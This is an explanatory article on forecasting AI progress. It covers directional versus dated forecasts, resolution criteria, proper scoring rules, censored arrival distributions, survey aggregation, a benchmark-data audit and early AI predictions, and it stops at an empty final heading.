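# Forecasting the Direction of AI and Forecasting Its Dates: What Can Be Checked and How the Forecasts Have Fared

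## Forecasts of direction and forecasts of dates

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do and later comparing the prediction with what happened. It is about as old as the field. Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted AI predictions into types, cite Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that a machine would pass his conversation test by 2000. Forecasts now come from researchers answering surveys, heads of AI companies, volunteers who enter probabilities on public websites, and statistical models that extend past trends.

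A *directional forecast* is an undated claim about which way AI will develop, by what means, or in what order, such as "larger models will keep improving". A *date-specific forecast* gives a date for a defined event or level of performance, with or without a probability, such as "an AI will win a mathematics olympiad by 2025".

A forecast can be right about the direction and wrong about the date. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 "partials", which had the direction right but failed a stated condition. The authors grade their own predictions, and they advise some suspicion of the partials. They describe the misses as sharing a problem of "Timing, more than direction". A fairly clear example is their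 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

Economists made this distinction long before AI forecasters did. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) argued that a student of markets can make "pattern predictions" about the general features of the order that will form, but can't predict any particular price, because too many of the facts that determine it are scattered among too many people. He thought pattern predictions could still be tested. He gave a test of his own account of unemployment that didn't specify a year, saying the account would be false if a general rise in wages failed to cause unemployment while the money supply stayed constant.

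### Seven forms of one claim

Forecasts range from "it will improve" to a full set of probabilities by year, with several forms in between that vary in how specific they are. The table below shows each form applied to one subject, AI proving important new theorems. Some entries mention the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Human mathematicians have solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

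| Form | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare direction | AI will get better at proving new theorems. | Nothing definite, since any standstill may end |
| Mechanism | More training computation will let AI prove harder theorems. | Much larger training runs that bring no gain |
| Order | AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem before humans solve another. | A human solution that comes first |
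| Rate | The number of open problems that AI solves each year will keep doubling annually. | A year without a doubling |
| Level at a date | By the end of 2027 AI will have solved half of a published list of 100 open problems. | A count below 50 when 2028 begins |
| Event by a date | AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030. | No AI solution when 2031 begins |
| Arrival distribution | The chance of that event is 25% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 75% by 2045. | No single outcome |

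A forecast can be right about the direction of AI but wrong about the mechanism. If AI gets much better at proving theorems because of better algorithms or closer guidance from mathematicians, a forecast that credited computation was wrong about the cause. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, count computing trends and scaling laws among the inputs that carry real predictive signal. A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, data or training computation. Attributing an ability to a particular cause is harder. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record of 62 selected AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training computation and a score on one widely used measure of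 ability. Costa notes that a line through seven points cannot separate the effect of computation from that of algorithms, data or a change in testing.

Level claims usually rest on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems. The score makes the claim easy to check, but it may not measure what the reader cares about. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that two people can agree on how fast scores will rise and still disagree by years about when machines will match human workers, because one thinks the scores mean less.

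The order form and the last two forms have all been used in real questions. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities, isinlor (2020) asked whether an AI would solve the next Millennium problem, and the combined forecast stood at 38% in November 2025. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, posted on the same site by clearthis and Caracoa, set a deadline of July 2025, and 73 forecasters together gave it 1%. Neither figure shows when most of these people expected the event. Showing that requires an *arrival distribution*, a forecast that spreads probability over the years in which the event might happen.

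Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is a question of this type. Its 17 forecasters put the *median date*, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, at December 2035. They put 26.5% of the probability before 2030 and 7.3% after January 2070. Quoting only "2035" leaves out most of this information. In July 2025, a betting market on a similar question, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, had 31% on 2025 to 2029 and 33% on 2030 to 2034, so its median fell in the early 2030s. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* (2026), which collects median dates from such sites, warns readers not to treat specific months or years as definitive.

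### What can confirm a forecast and what can refute it

A single proof would confirm the claim that AI will eventually prove an important new theorem, but no run of failures can refute it, because the proof may always come next year. That same proof would refute the claim that AI will never prove such a theorem, which no amount of waiting can confirm. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on the fact that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, no number of observations can verify a universal law, while one genuine exception refutes it. The law of conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, which has the same form as "AI will never do X."

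A forecast with a deadline can be shown false as well as true. If someone has defined "important", we can tell at the end of 2030 whether "AI will prove an important new theorem by the end of 2030" was correct. The forecast could come true at any time before then, but it can't be shown false until the deadline. Someone who reviews a batch of "by 2030" forecasts in 2028 can therefore find hits but no misses, so the tally isn't a reliable measure of the forecasts' accuracy.

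A claim about which of two events will happen first can be refuted even if it gives no date. If a human mathematician had solved the next Millennium problem in 2023, the forecast "AI first" would have been refuted that day, though nobody had said when AI would solve one. Such a claim can't be settled if neither event happens, so question writers add a closing date. For example, isinlor's question closes to new forecasts at the end of 2029.

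A claim about a rate can be tested over any interval long enough to measure it. Combined with a threshold, it also gives a date. If a quantity is *L₀* today and doubles every *T* months, it reaches *L* after *T* × log₂(*L*/*L₀*) months. The usual example in AI is the *time horizon*, which the testing organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Going from one-hour tasks to month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) takes 7.4 doublings, or 44 months at six months per doubling.

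This calculation depends on the test staying the same, but METR revised it. Costa compared the seven systems that had scores on both versions and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. So if a forecaster had correctly predicted a doubling every six months on the old version, the new version would show one roughly every five months with no change in the AI, and the 44 months would shrink to 37. The estimate is rough because it rests on only seven systems (Costa's interval runs from 4.3 to 5.9 months), but a claimed rate is ambiguous unless it names the version of the test.

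A single outcome cannot refute a forecast that gives a probability between 0% and 100%. In *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (The Wall Street Journal, 2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recall a prediction market that gave a 75% chance of the US Supreme Court striking down President Obama's health law. When the court upheld the law, a prominent journalist called the forecast wrong, although the market had left a 25% chance of that outcome. Judging such forecasts takes many of them and a scoring formula.

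### Resolution criteria

Popper also saw that refutation is less automatic in practice than in logic, because somebody has to accept that the exception really occurred. He compared this step to a jury's verdict, and he wanted scientists to agree beforehand which observations would count against a theory. Forecasters do the same with *resolution criteria*, the rules written in advance that decide whether a forecast came true. The instructions for drafting questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) require the writer to define every relevant term, and they require a source that gives the answer unambiguously on the closing day.

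The running example shows how much depends on the rule. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) records that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI, and a computer has checked every step. AI had helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in the ordinary sense of the words, but that does not settle whether a given forecast came true.

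The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments, how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. Because "substantially assist" is vague, the institute required its own jury of five specialists to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". For "solved", it used the Clay Mathematics Institute's criteria. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says Clay's rules set three conditions: publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

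Because of the two-year wait, a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025 to count for the 2027 question, and Mayland gave that only 2%. (He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median.) The Riemann proof came almost a year too late. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reported that Alpöge posted it on a personal website as computer-checkable code rather than as a research paper, so its two-year wait may not even have begun. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that, according to Clay, formal verification alone does not meet the rules and mathematicians must also understand the proof. The award for the Poincaré conjecture came seven years after publication. Mayland's 2% will almost certainly score well, but mainly because of the prize's rules rather than the limits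 of AI.

Other rules would treat the same proof differently. The Metaculus question requires that the AI be "operating independently" and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A mathematician guided this work, so it probably fails the first condition, and it has not yet met the second. A betting market with a June 2025 deadline, *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, required only two reputable papers crediting an AI as the primary solver, regardless of Clay's opinion.

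*If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, an essay on choosing events to forecast, favors events that depend only on what the AI can do and on no other facts about the world. A verdict from the Clay Mathematics Institute fails that test badly, because the institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives it sole authority to interpret its own conditions. An official body does, however, provide a clear answer that nobody has to argue over. To get that clarity, question writers often forecast an institution's decisions along with the technology, and readers of the results need to know that they did.

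### Words that leave a dated claim open

The forecast "AI will reach human-level mathematics by 2030" has a date but still cannot be settled, because it doesn't define "human level". That could mean the average adult, a doctoral student or the best living specialist, working for an hour or for ten years, with or without a computer. Costa notes that any human baseline has to specify the people, their expertise, their tools and their time. Forecasts that use the word "understand" are even harder to settle. A sceptic can accept every line of the Riemann proof and still deny that Claude understood any of it. Unless the forecaster said beforehand what would count as understanding, no observation can resolve the disagreement.

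Forecasters have struggled for years to agree on what they are forecasting. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* reports at least five working definitions of "human-level artificial general intelligence", and the choice among definitions can move a forecast by decades. Surveys of AI researchers cover both *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the full automation of labour, which requires employers to use the machines. Sarma and colleagues report that the same 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

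In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That period has begun. The Riemann proof is surely evidence about mathematics, but the wording leaves unclear how many disciplines count as "most", and whether an ability counts when an expert has to steer it. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had to make the prediction more precise before it could argue with it.

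Vague odds cause a similar problem. In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the analyst behind the phrase, meant about 65%. Tetlock and Gardner write that when he asked his colleagues what they took it to mean, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, suspected that pundits benefit from such vagueness, because a claim without conditions, a time frame or a likelihood can never embarrass its author.

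Precise definitions take work, and a narrow one may miss what people wanted to know. *Hurdles of using forecasting* favours asking several overlapping questions about one concept and combining the answers into an index. It acknowledges that even then, a phrase like "disempowering humanity" stays ambiguous, and a question about it may not be resolved until the answer is no longer useful.

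## How each kind of forecast is scored

Once a question has clear resolution criteria, a formula can turn a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The best-known formula comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that wouldn't tempt forecasters at the US Weather Bureau to state anything other than what they believed. In the form most people now use, the Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

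(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 60% costs 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% pays 0.25 every time. (Brier added up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so his own figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* can expect an average score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², or (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. If the score were instead the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, someone who believed 60% would expect a score of 0.48 by stating 60% and a better score of 0.40 by stating 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules,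 Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe, and *strictly proper* if no other statement does as well.

The other common formula, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. Its main advantage is that the gap between two forecasters' scores shows how strongly the outcome favours one over the other. If one forecaster gave an event 60%, another gave it 5%, and it happened, the outcome favours the first by a factor of 0.60/0.05, or 12. A reader who had thought both equally likely to be right should now put the odds at 12 to 1 in favour of the first. If the event had not happened, the outcome would have favoured the second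 by a factor of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. Ratios from independent questions multiply, so evidence for one forecaster over another can build up quickly.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on events that nearly everyone thought unlikely. If such an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are much further apart, at about −4.6 and −6.9 (using natural logarithms), and anyone who said 0% gets minus infinity. This heavy penalty suits questions about AI breakthroughs, where forecasters often disagree about whether a chance is small or negligible, but it also means that one wrongly settled question can ruin a good forecaster's record.

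### Calibration and the base rate

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Brier grouped 85 forecasts of rain by the probability stated. When the forecasters put the chance below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When they put it at 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so those probabilities were much too high.

Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Someone whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time will get between five and nine right in about 92% of batches of ten, so ten forecasts are too few to distinguish that person from someone whose true rate is 60% or 80%. Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting the arrival of human-level AI. For the longest-range questions, there are almost no resolved forecasts to group.

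Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting whether each of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. This second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% forecasts did. The Brier score correctly ranks the second forecaster higher, with a total penalty of 0.85 compared with 0.99 for the first.

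The 1% in that example is a *base rate*, or how often this kind of outcome happens anyway. A forecaster has to beat it to show skill. Brier worked through ten actual forecasts from a period when it rained on three of ten occasions. They scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Stating 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasters cut the penalty by more than half. Nobody knew the 30% in advance, and someone relying on past weather records might have said 20% every time, which would have scored 0.44.

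Base rates also make it risky to compare average scores from different sets of questions. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate *b* can expect a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues calculate that in a set with fifty questions of each type, perfect foresight about the rare events lowers the average from about 0.149 to 0.125. A moderate improvement on the coin flips, from 0.25 to 0.15 per question, lowers it to about 0.099. Foreseeing improbable AI milestones may therefore improve a forecaster's average Brier score less than being slightly better at ordinary politics.

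### Scoring a directional call

Scoring a directional forecast first requires splitting it into predictions about fixed periods, such as "the best score on this benchmark will be higher a year from now". Simply counting how many of these predictions were right can be very misleading.

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army, began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching example from an Australian weather research centre, lists 2,803 forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

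AI benchmarks have the same problem in the opposite direction, because scores usually go up. Suppose they rise in 95% of years. One correct "up" call then favours a forecaster over someone who quotes the base rate by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and it reaches that maximum only if the forecaster was certain. Ten independent correct calls made with certainty raise the factor to about 1.67, and it would take 49 in a row to match the factor of 12 from the single 60% forecast above. One wrong call made with certainty reduces the factor to zero.

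Financial forecasters have long dealt with this, since stock prices also rise more often than they fall. The main directional measure in *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (2026), a study of stock-price forecasts, is the percentage of correct calls minus the percentage that always predicting "up" would have got right over the same periods. By that measure, Finley's score is −1.6 percentage points.

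That seems unfair to Finley, who did know something about tornadoes. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, proposed a different comparison, with the success rate expected if the forecasts and the outcomes had nothing to do with each other. Let *P* be the share of calls that were right, *P*ᵤ the share of periods in which the quantity went up, and *F*ᵤ the share of forecasts that said "up". Unrelated forecasts would be right with frequency

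*P*\* = *P*ᵤ*F*ᵤ + (1 − *P*ᵤ)(1 − *F*ᵤ)

The test statistic, as the documentation of the software library statsmodels sets it out, is

*S* = (*P* − *P*\*) / √(*V* − *W*)

with *V* = *P*\*(1 − *P*\*)/*n* and *W* = [(2*P*ᵤ − 1)²*F*ᵤ(1 − *F*ᵤ) + (2*F*ᵤ − 1)²*P*ᵤ(1 − *P*ᵤ)]/*n*, where *n* is the number of calls. *V* is the sampling variance of the success rate, and *W* corrects for estimating *P*\* from the same data. With no skill and many calls, *S* behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so values above 2 are uncommon.

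For Finley, counting "tornado" as "up", *P*\* is 94.7%. He was right 96.6% of the time, which is only slightly better, but over 2,803 forecasts that difference gives an *S* of about 20. (The true figure should be lower, because neighbouring regions share their weather and so the forecasts weren't independent.) So Finley's forecasts did contain information about where tornadoes would strike, even though he made more errors than someone who never forecast one.

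The same test gives no result for a forecaster who says "up" every year, such as one who repeats "AI will keep improving" annually. *F*ᵤ is then 1, which makes *P* equal to *P*\* and *V* equal to *W*, so *S* becomes zero divided by zero. R Documentation's *dac_test*, a manual page for another version of the test, states that that version doesn't work with constant forecasts either. To show skill by this test, a forecaster must sometimes predict that progress will stall.

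Even that may not help much over a short record. Suppose scores rise in 19 years out of 20 and a forecaster correctly names the one exception. Someone who picked one year at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing the same. The normal approximation is useless here, because *S* comes out at about 4.5, which would normally be overwhelming evidence.

A fairer benchmark for people who predicted a trend before it was familiar is the probability that informed people gave it at the time. If informed people gave a further rise a 50% chance, each correct "up" call favours the forecaster by a factor of up to 2, and four correct calls by a factor of up to 16. The 95% figure is a fair benchmark only for people who made their forecasts once the pattern was well known. It is hard to find out what informed people believed at the time, since few of them wrote down a number.

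### Scoring an event that has not happened yet

A scorer can grade an arrival distribution before the event happens. If the event happens at time *t*, the logarithmic score is ln *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) is the probability per year that the forecaster gave to that time. If it hasn't happened by time *c*, the score is ln(1 − *F*(*c*)), the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to its taking longer than *c*. Statisticians call the second case *censored*, because only a lower bound on the date is known. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores of this type stay proper as long as the time when observation stops is independent of the event's date. A reviewer breaks that condition, for example, by waiting for a breakthrough before grading the forecasts.

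Comparing two simple forecasters shows how much can be learned early. Both assume that, if the event hasn't happened yet, it has the same chance of happening each year, which statisticians call a constant hazard. The early forecaster's median is 10 years away, which implies a 6.7% chance each year. The late forecaster's median is 50 years away, which implies about 1.4%.

If the event arrives in year 5, the outcome favours the early forecaster by a factor of about 3.8, because the early forecaster gave that moment a probability of 0.049 per year and the late forecaster gave it 0.013. If year 5 passes without the event, the outcome favours the late forecaster by a factor of only about 1.3, because the late forecaster gave that a 93% chance and the early forecaster gave it 71%. The table shows the same calculation for other years.

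| Years after the forecasts | The event arrives at that point | The event has still not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favours early by 4.7 | Favours late by 1.06 |
| 5 | Favours early by 3.8 | Favours late by 1.3 |
| 10 | Favours early by 2.9 | Favours late by 1.7 |
| 20 | Favours early by 1.6 | Favours late by 3.0 |
| 30 | Favours late by 1.06 | Favours late by 5.3 |

Early scoring is therefore possible but weak. Even if the early forecaster is exactly right, there is a 71% chance that nothing has happened by year 5, and the score then slightly favours the late forecaster. An arrival in year 5 would favour the early forecaster as strongly as 24 years without an arrival would favour the late one. The table also shows that a forecaster can miss their median and still score better than the other. An arrival in year 20 comes ten years after the early forecaster's median but still favours the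 early forecaster, because the late forecaster was further off.

Testing many milestones with these same two medians would give a stronger result. If none of ten independent milestones had arrived by year 5, the result would favour the late forecaster by a factor of 16. If three had arrived just before the end of year 5 and the other seven still hadn't arrived, it would favour the early forecaster by a factor of about 8.

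A review that scores only the events that have happened, because those have definite dates, can favor forecasters who predict too early. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, tested this on 10,000 simulated product failures with five invented forecasters. One had the best information and used it correctly, while another had the same information but consistently predicted failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those cases alone, the forecaster who predicted too early scored better, with an average penalty of 0.237 against 0.315. (The penalty is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible deadline.) When they included the products still working at the cut-off, using a score designed for such censored cases, the forecaster who used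 the information correctly scored better. A review of AI forecasts that covers only the milestones AI has reached will favor people with early dates in the same way.

Taggart and colleagues also prove that a forecast that gives only a median date can be scored fairly under censoring, but one that gives only a mean date can't, because the mean depends on what happens long after the cut-off. Their score for medians treats all dates after the cut-off as identical. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, forecasters with medians of 2035 and 2090 get the same score, and only their full distributions would distinguish them this early.

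Because waiting provides only weak evidence, it is also hard to show that cautious forecasters are wrong. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It will take 50 years on average to occur, and until then the people who said 2% will have a slightly worse record than the people who said roughly 0%. Under the logarithmic score, ten quiet years favour the second group by a factor of about 1.2. If the second group meant 0.1%, the year of the catastrophe favours the first group by a factor of 20. Over a short record, always predicting no change can look like skill, and so can always predicting a rise.

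### How survey answers become dates

Most published survey dates come from arrival distributions that analysts constructed from respondents' answers. In the large surveys of AI researchers, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year at which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey data to measure how much these steps affect the result.

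The analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. This distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points. In the worst individual cases, the fitted curve matched two answers and missed the third. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every answer, the combined dates hardly changed. Changing the measure of fit also made little difference.

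Other choices mattered far more. The earlier analysts took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, and Adamczewski took the median. If three people give 2%, 5% and 80% for some year, the mean is 29% and the median is 5%. Because a minority of respondents expected machines to match humans soon, the mean gives higher probabilities for the early years and lower ones for the distant future. The survey also asked one group when machines would be able to do every task (HLMI) and another group when they could do every occupation. Adamczewski considers these nearly the same question and combined the answers with equal weight.

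| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The survey's published middle figure for occupations is 2116; the table shows Adamczewski's run of the same method. The wording of the probability question also shifted the dates. The median respondent said 20 years when asked how long it would be until there was a 50% chance of HLMI. When the question asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only for a span of 40 years.

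It isn't obvious which analysis is right. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean, and chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years. The probability that machines can do every task by 2031 is 20% in the first row of the table and considerably lower in the third, so any later score for the experts in this survey also depends on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the curve instead of one median year, along with the spread of opinion. In the combined version, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

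### What spoils a record

All of these scores assume a complete list of forecasts, written down before the outcomes were known. Public records of AI predictions rarely meet that standard. Someone who makes twenty independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has an 88% chance of at least one impressive hit to quote afterwards. Sempere cites a review of futurists by the programmer Dan Luu, who found that the poor forecasters among them often used a few accurate-sounding predictions to promote their next ones. A reader who sees only the hits can't calculate a score, because the calculation also needs the misses.

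Choosing the questions afterwards skews scores in a similar way, even if nobody is trying to deceive. Paleka and colleagues studied tests in which researchers ask AI systems to forecast events that have already happened. Some researchers had written the questions from later news reports, which mostly cover things that occurred. In one of these sets, simple classifiers could reach over 80% accuracy by exploiting patterns in the questions. Other sets included long-range questions only if they had already been settled. A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can be settled early only by a "yes", so its presence in the set reveals the answer. The same bias arises when someone lists AI milestones in 2026 and checks who predicted them, because the list will contain the milestones that people now find memorable, which are mostly the ones AI has reached.

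Questions that depend on the same event are a subtler problem, and probably a worse one for AI. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 US presidential election, which affected the answers to many questions about 2025. If fifty questions all depend on one even-odds election, an honest forecaster answers 50% to each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes one winner has an even chance of scoring a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. The gambler's average of 0.5 is twice as bad, but if enough gamblers enter a contest, one of them will almost certainly finish first. The winner of one 2022 contest admitted that he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

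AI milestones are correlated in much the same way. One generation of stronger models may pass a mathematics contest, a programming contest and a medical examination within months of each other. The factor of 16 for ten events that did not happen applies only if the events are independent. If a single development decides all ten, the factor is only about 1.3. Real cases will lie somewhere in between, and nobody knows exactly where. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that one lucky guess can't determine a forecaster's whole record.

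Disputes over the answers also distort scores. Polymarket, a betting site, has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or controversial ways, and researchers who used an AI search tool to settle questions reported error rates of 1% to 5%. Suppose that 2% of the recorded answers are wrong. A forecaster who is rightly 99.9% sure of an event then gets the best expected logarithmic score by saying about 98%, the chance that the recorded answer will be "yes". The rule is therefore no longer proper for the event itself, which matters little for a forecast of 60% but a lot for anyone who claims near-certainty about a milestone with fuzzy criteria.

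Benchmarks can also stop measuring progress before a forecast's target date. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test can't register further improvement. A correct forecast that AI will keep improving is then scored as wrong. Researchers respond by releasing a harder version, and forecasters have to convert scores between versions, as with METR's revised time horizon.

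Costa also compared six systems that had taken both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a scale based on the odds of a correct answer, a gain on the old test matched almost the same gain on the new one (a slope of 0.98). The slope was 1.31 using raw percentages and 1.98 using their logarithms, differences that come entirely from the analyst's choice of scale. Costa estimates that reliably detecting whether gains on one version of a test are stretched by 10% relative to another would take roughly 23 to 31 systems that had taken both.

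### The 2026 audit

Costa ended up writing about measurement, but the project began as an attempt to forecast when the most advanced AI systems would reach milestones in ability, using public evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa planned to relate ability to training computation, then use projected growth in computation to date each milestone. The database covered 62 systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 recorded events, including model releases, test results and corrections. The database worked, but it couldn't supply the relationship between ability and computation that the dates depended on.

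Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training computation and a time horizon from METR. The 35 open-weight systems, whose trained models anyone can download, all had a computation estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 of the 27 had no computation estimate, including every one released in 2026. It would have been wrong to fill these gaps as if they were random, because whether a company publishes its computation depends on the company and the year.

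Most of the remaining evidence also came from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). Those results share a set of tasks and a method of analysis, so an error in either would affect all of them. Costa calculates that the whole collection is about as diverse as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources.

Costa concludes that anyone who publishes a dated forecast should specify the target, the benchmark version and how that version connects to earlier ones. They should also report which observations support the trend, how far the sources depend on one another, and exactly which system was tested, including its tools and computing budget. Finally, they should commit to a test against past data with a proper scoring rule. Few published forecasts meet all these requirements, which would be demanding even for a research institute.

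The audit's percentages describe the 62 systems Costa chose for it, not the whole field. The companies know how much computation they used, so they may be able to fit the relationship that outsiders can't. A trend in scores against release dates needs no estimate of computation, and Costa accepts that such a model may be useful.

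## Before 2016: dates for human-level AI

The founders of AI research dated some of their predictions but met hardly any of Costa's other requirements. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old predictions to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that people usually quote this one without its context. Simon meant what would be technically possible, and he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1980 machines were still far from meeting even the technical claim.

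Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrongly predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine by Brad Darrach quotes him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. A colleague who had spent time with Darrach said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". The quotation is too doubtful to count against Minsky. He later recalled having agreed with John McCarthy, a third founder, that success would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981.

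Most computer scientists were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The first two periods ended in 1992 and 2022, so the largest group was right.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He made a directional criticism, that the methods of the day, which had computers follow explicit rules for handling symbols, would not produce human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser expected a poor argument but concluded that Dreyfus was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often carelessly called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by those methods. Read literally, such claims go much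 further than his argument.

In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, guessed that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of machine, in which groups of components work together and no single component has a simple job. That fairly describes a neural network. In 1963 he said he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two. Both remarks have held up well, which is probably one reason people still quote them.

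### Ninety-five dates

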